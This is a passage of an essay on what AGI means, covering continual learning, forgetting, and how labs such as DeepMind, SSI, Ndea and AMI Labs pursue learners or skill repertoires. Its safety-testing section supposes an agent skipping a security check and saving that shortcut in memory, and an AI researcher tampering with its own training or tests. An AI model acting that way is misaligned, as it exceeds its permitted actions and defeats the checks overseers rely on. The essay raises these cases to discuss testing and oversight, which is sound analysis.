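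Other methods reduce the damage, mostly by holding the model close to its earlier state, for example by mixing old training material with the new. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (2026) instead rewrites the new material in terms of skills the model already has. In the most favourable case, with a model of three billion weights learning mathematics, this cut the largest drop in performance from 42.4 points to 7.1. On the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. He is expressing confidence in his own approach, and experiments on language models have so far greatly reduced forgetting but not eliminated it.

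Even a cure would leave a practical obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model after release is that it loses its certification. Safety reviews, test results and official approvals apply to one particular set of weights. If the tool-hire firm let its model train on each day's work, it would start every morning with a model that nobody had tested. A bad note can also change how the model behaves, but the firm's manager can read the file, find the line that says refunds above £2,000 need approval, and correct it to £200.

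## How the definitions shape research programmes

Whether a model should keep learning after its release depends partly on what its developers want to build, and AI laboratories choose differently because they have different aims. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI along two axes. The first is whether a machine can do tasks straight away or can learn to do them. The second is the range of tasks, which may be anything at all or only the important things humans can do.

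The first axis, learning versus knowing, has more effect on a researcher's daily work. If the aim is a machine that can do tasks, the obvious plan is to find the tasks it fails and train it on them. If the aim is a machine that can learn, this training may only hide its weakness at learning, so the researcher looks for a better learning method.

### DeepMind's games

Legg founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as the first company to make building AI that could rival or exceed human intelligence its main mission. Its early work fits Legg's definition closely. An agent that succeeds in a wide range of environments needs many environments to practise in, and video games were an easy source of them, with scores that could serve as rewards. DeepMind ran DQN with the same settings on 49 Atari games.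 A programmer could have written a better Pong player by hand, but it would not have counted as progress towards an agent that succeeds across many environments.

With each new game-playing program, DeepMind also supplied less human knowledge or covered more games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, and MuZero added Atari games and was not given the rules. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, only the wider range of games raises a program's score. Under Chollet's measure, having less built-in knowledge would also raise the score, but needing millions of practice games would lower it.

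Legg later helped write "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by what they can do. By then, language models could do many tasks that no game-playing agent could attempt, so a measure based on those tasks had become much more useful to the company.

### Learning from experience

Rich Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, still want to build agents that learn mainly by acting. They argued for this approach in a 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which predicts that AI will soon gain more from its own experience than from human data.

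The argument goes back to Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that methods that improve with more computing power, such as search and learning, have repeatedly beaten attempts to build human knowledge into machines. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's podcast that language models are both a good and a bad example of this, because they use enormous amounts of computing power but depend on a limited supply of text written by people.

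Sutton expects that once one robot has learned something, people will copy it so that the copies can continue from there instead of starting from nothing. He objects to a model whose weights never change while it is in use, and he finds it odd that anyone needs the phrase "continual learning", since he thinks all learning is continual.

Khurram Javed, another former student, gives a reason why learning can't stop. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build such agents. They are aiming for a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

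This view also leads them to reject synthetic data, the artificial training data that many laboratories now generate. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. To train it on synthetic data, a company would first have to employ people who understood echolocation well enough to say what good data looked like, which would be unnecessary if the drone learned from its own flights. When the interviewer pointed out that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that their engineers have to correct the simulation whenever it differs from the road. He would like the agent to make those corrections itself.

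Javed's reply mostly shows that simulation takes a lot of work, not that it fails. Companies will pay engineers to do that work for something as valuable as driving, and they have good reason to let a car make its early mistakes where it can't hit anyone. His argument is stronger for the many tasks too small or too unusual to justify a team of engineers.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pre-training or imitation. Kahn reports that by September the company had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders, and that three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. One of the three,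 Junhyuk Oh, has used AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms.

Silver and Sutton seem to have reached different plans from the same argument. Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it", which sounds like the kind of artificial world Sutton and Javed consider too small. An agent can practise faster in an artificial world; AlphaStar could never have played for 60,000 years in real time. But an agent that needs so much practice would be a poor learner by Chollet's measure, however little human knowledge it started with.

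### Safe Superintelligence, Ndea and AMI Labs

Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), also wants to build a learner. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that training them at a hundred times the present scale would not transform everything. He thinks some principle of learning is missing. He has opinions about what it is but would not discuss them, because companies no longer share such ideas freely.

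SSI planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling weaker products first, which would spare its researchers from competing in the market. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI and access to new hardware that would give it about ten times as much computing power. The announcement still described SSI as having "one goal and one product".

A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion and reported that an investor, Gavin Baker, expected its first language model within days. It also repeated speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document. No launch seems to have followed by early December, and SSI has not confirmed the speculation. NVIDIA saw some of the research before investing, which is better evidence than a rumour, but it also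 stands to benefit from SSI's success because it sells the chips.

The first goal of Chollet's company, Ndea, is to merge deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with *program synthesis*, the search for a program that fits some examples. This goal follows from his definition of intelligence as learning a skill from little experience, because three examples may be enough to identify a short program, which will then work on new cases of the same kind.

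Searching for the right program is hard because there are so many possible ones. Suppose a puzzle needs ten steps, with 50 operations to choose from at each. That gives 50¹⁰ programs, or nearly 100 million billion. If a neural network could narrow each choice to three likely operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, would remain. One system that did well on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 used language models to write and test programs, so combining neural networks with program search works on such puzzles. But those models had read a vast amount of text and code, so their success doesn't show that a machine can learn this way from little experience.

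After leaving Meta, LeCun founded AMI Labs to build AI around *world models*, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, explain why a world model would help a system adapt quickly. A robot that can predict what happens when it tilts a jug can plan how to water a plant without having practised. They want the model to predict a compact description of the situation, because the full picture contains too much unpredictable detail. For example, a self-driving car has to track where the road goes but can ignore how each leaf on a roadside tree will move.

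Advocates of world models also argue that a system that predicts one word after another will make mistakes in long outputs. If it has a 1% chance of a mistake at each word, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 words without one (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent. Models that reason at length often correct a wrong step, and they could not have proved difficult theorems otherwise. The case for world models is stronger where it rests on planning in the physical world, at which language models have done worse than at mathematics.

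### Widening the repertoire one task at a time

The largest laboratories have mostly taken the other route. Sutskever has heard that all of them have teams that write new environments for reinforcement learning and add them to training. Such an environment might contain a broken program, tools to repair it and automatic checks that decide the reward. The model makes thousands of attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

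Reed (2026) reports in *The Goodhart Singularity* that one engineer at Mechanize, a company that builds environments, may spend a week correcting a single failure observed in a leading model. Earlier models gained many abilities at once when developers made them larger, but Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang as saying that developers now have to work to unlock each one.

Sutskever suspects that developers also choose environments that resemble the tests they want their next model to pass. This would help explain why a model with excellent test results could fix a bug by introducing a second one, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Patel sees two possible responses. Developers could widen the range of things a model can do by adding environments that teach good judgement as well as correct code, or they could make it a better learner by finding a way for practice in one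 environment to improve its performance in others.

Models have probably learned more from training in environments than Reed thinks. He wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that this training produces more than piecemeal gains. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, even in the standard harness. OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, but the private games had different rules, so at least some of what it had practised must have carried over.

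### The turn towards automated research

Reed argues that the AI industry once stood out for its search for general intelligence but has since narrowed its effort to coding and AI research. The industry hopes that an AI able to do this research will build a better one, and that its successors will soon acquire the other abilities. Kahn likewise reports that many leading companies are working towards AI that can improve future versions of itself with little or no human help.

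The plan lets a laboratory put off choosing between learning and knowing. An automated researcher could write environments much faster than Mechanize's engineers, or it could discover the learning method that Sutskever thinks is missing. Reed doubts that either approach would quickly produce a superintelligence that is good at everything.

His objection to the first is that an AI becomes good at what it can practise, and for most work there is nothing to practise on. Programmers put their actual work online, as code. For other jobs, the training text is mostly advice and descriptions, and a model that could predict every word of a president's biography might still not know how to become president. Learning efficiently from data doesn't help with jobs for which the data doesn't exist.

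Simulating the work would require knowing what counts as success. On SWE-Bench, a test in which models repair real software, human maintainers would reject almost half the repairs that automatic graders accept. In business, nobody can know in advance what customers will want, because that information does not exist until they choose. An isolated AI would therefore get better at its own tests and only appear to approach superintelligence. Reed's title comes from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

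He rejects the second possibility for a similar reason. Evolution had a varied set of real problems, he points out, and without one the automated researchers could not tell which learning method was best.

The example of evolution supports the other side, since people can learn algebra and other subjects that played no part in shaping their brains. A laboratory might therefore find a good general learning method by testing it on mathematics, programming and games, and the method might then work on jobs that nobody had simulated. Reed would still be right that the system had to learn those jobs outside the laboratory. His argument is strongest against the idea that an AI could acquire every skill it needs inside a data centre, and weakest for mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the work without feedback from customers.

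### What safety testers can cover

If AGI is a large, fixed repertoire, testers can examine it before release, because any ability or tendency they are looking for is already in the model. They might check whether a model will lie about its own work or help someone make a weapon, and the results apply to every copy because all copies have the same weights. However, they can try only a sample of situations, and a better harness may later bring out abilities they missed, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

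A system that learns on the job will lack much of its eventual knowledge when it is released. Sutskever expects his "superintelligent 15-year-old" to go through a period of trial and error after it starts work. If it is going to become a chemist, testing its chemistry on the first day will reveal little about what it could make a year later. Its goals could also change as it learns. If copies pooled what they learned in different jobs, as Patel expects, a developer might release a system with almost no professional skills and end up with one that had the skills of every profession.

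Byrnes expects powerful AI to learn more like a brain does. Since nobody can examine what such a machine will eventually know, he studies the learning algorithm and the reward that would drive it, and asks which reward, if any, would produce an agent that people would want to live with. He takes some encouragement from humans, who also learn from rewards and make plans but usually care about at least some other people. He spent years working out how the brain's inborn rewards give rise to social instincts, such as wanting to impress friends and be kind to them, and has more recently tried to apply the results to reinforcement learning.

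This approach doesn't depend on predicting what the machine will learn, but nobody can yet test it on the kind of machine it concerns. A reward that makes a small learner friendly might have a different effect on one that can find ways around it.

Testers could assess a learner too, by sending several copies through different jobs before release and examining each one afterwards, or by repeating the tests at intervals, as airlines do with pilots. Patel favours releasing powerful AI gradually, because aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable as people used them and corrected the faults they found. The comparison with aeroplanes is imperfect, since a learner, unlike an aeroplane, can change itself between inspections. Sutskever told Patel that he now considers gradual release more important than he used to.

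Language-model agents already fall between the two cases, because the notes they save can change what they do next. Suppose an agent in an accounts office finds that it can finish faster by skipping a security check, and saves this as a tip that every later session will start with. Testers who examined the model with an empty memory would not have seen the tip or its effects.

How serious this is depends on how much a model can learn from notes. Byrnes thinks notes cannot give a model an understanding of a really new field. If he is right, tests before release cover most of what an agent could become, and a manager can check the rest by reading the notes. If his critics are right that a model can write itself explanations and build on them, testers should treat the model and its memory as one learner and retest it as the memory grows.

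A laboratory that automated AI research would use its AI researcher internally before releasing anything, so a test just before public release could come too late, after the AI had already helped to design its successor. Reed thinks AI policy's current attention to internal use may be misplaced, because broad abilities will have to come from work in the wider economy, where outsiders can see them developing. But even if he is right about broad abilities, an AI that is good only at coding and AI research could do harm inside a laboratory, since those are the skills it would need to tamper with its own training or tests.

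### Whether AGI should be the goal at all

In "Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" (2025), Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that talk of AGI makes six traps worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume that they want the same thing. Another is "generality debt", in which developers promise a system that will be good for everything and so can put off deciding what it is for, who should benefit and how to tell whether it works. The paper recommends more specific goals, a variety of approaches and a larger role for other disciplines and the public.

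The research programmes give the first complaint some support. SSI and the largest laboratories can all say they are working towards human-level AI or beyond, but SSI is trying to build a system that learns as a student does, while the others are adding to a list of skills. The turn towards automated research could also be a case of generality debt, since it leaves a future machine to work out how to do everything else.

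Goldfeder and colleagues agree that AGI is a poor goal but want to replace it with another, superhuman adaptable intelligence. They also complain that "homogeneity kills research" and that too many laboratories are building the same kind of language model. It is not obvious that a new single goal would solve this problem, although they argue that theirs would encourage many different specialists.

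A defender of AGI can answer, much as Legg and Hutter defended their definition, that machines that succeed at many kinds of problem are worth having, whatever we call them, and that few specific goals would lead anyone to build them. A team that wanted only to win at Go would have had little reason to make its program learn chess, or to test one algorithm on 49 video games. This is a good reason for some laboratories to pursue generality, but a weaker one for a whole field to do so. DeepMind itself built AlphaFold, one of its most useful systems, by specialising.
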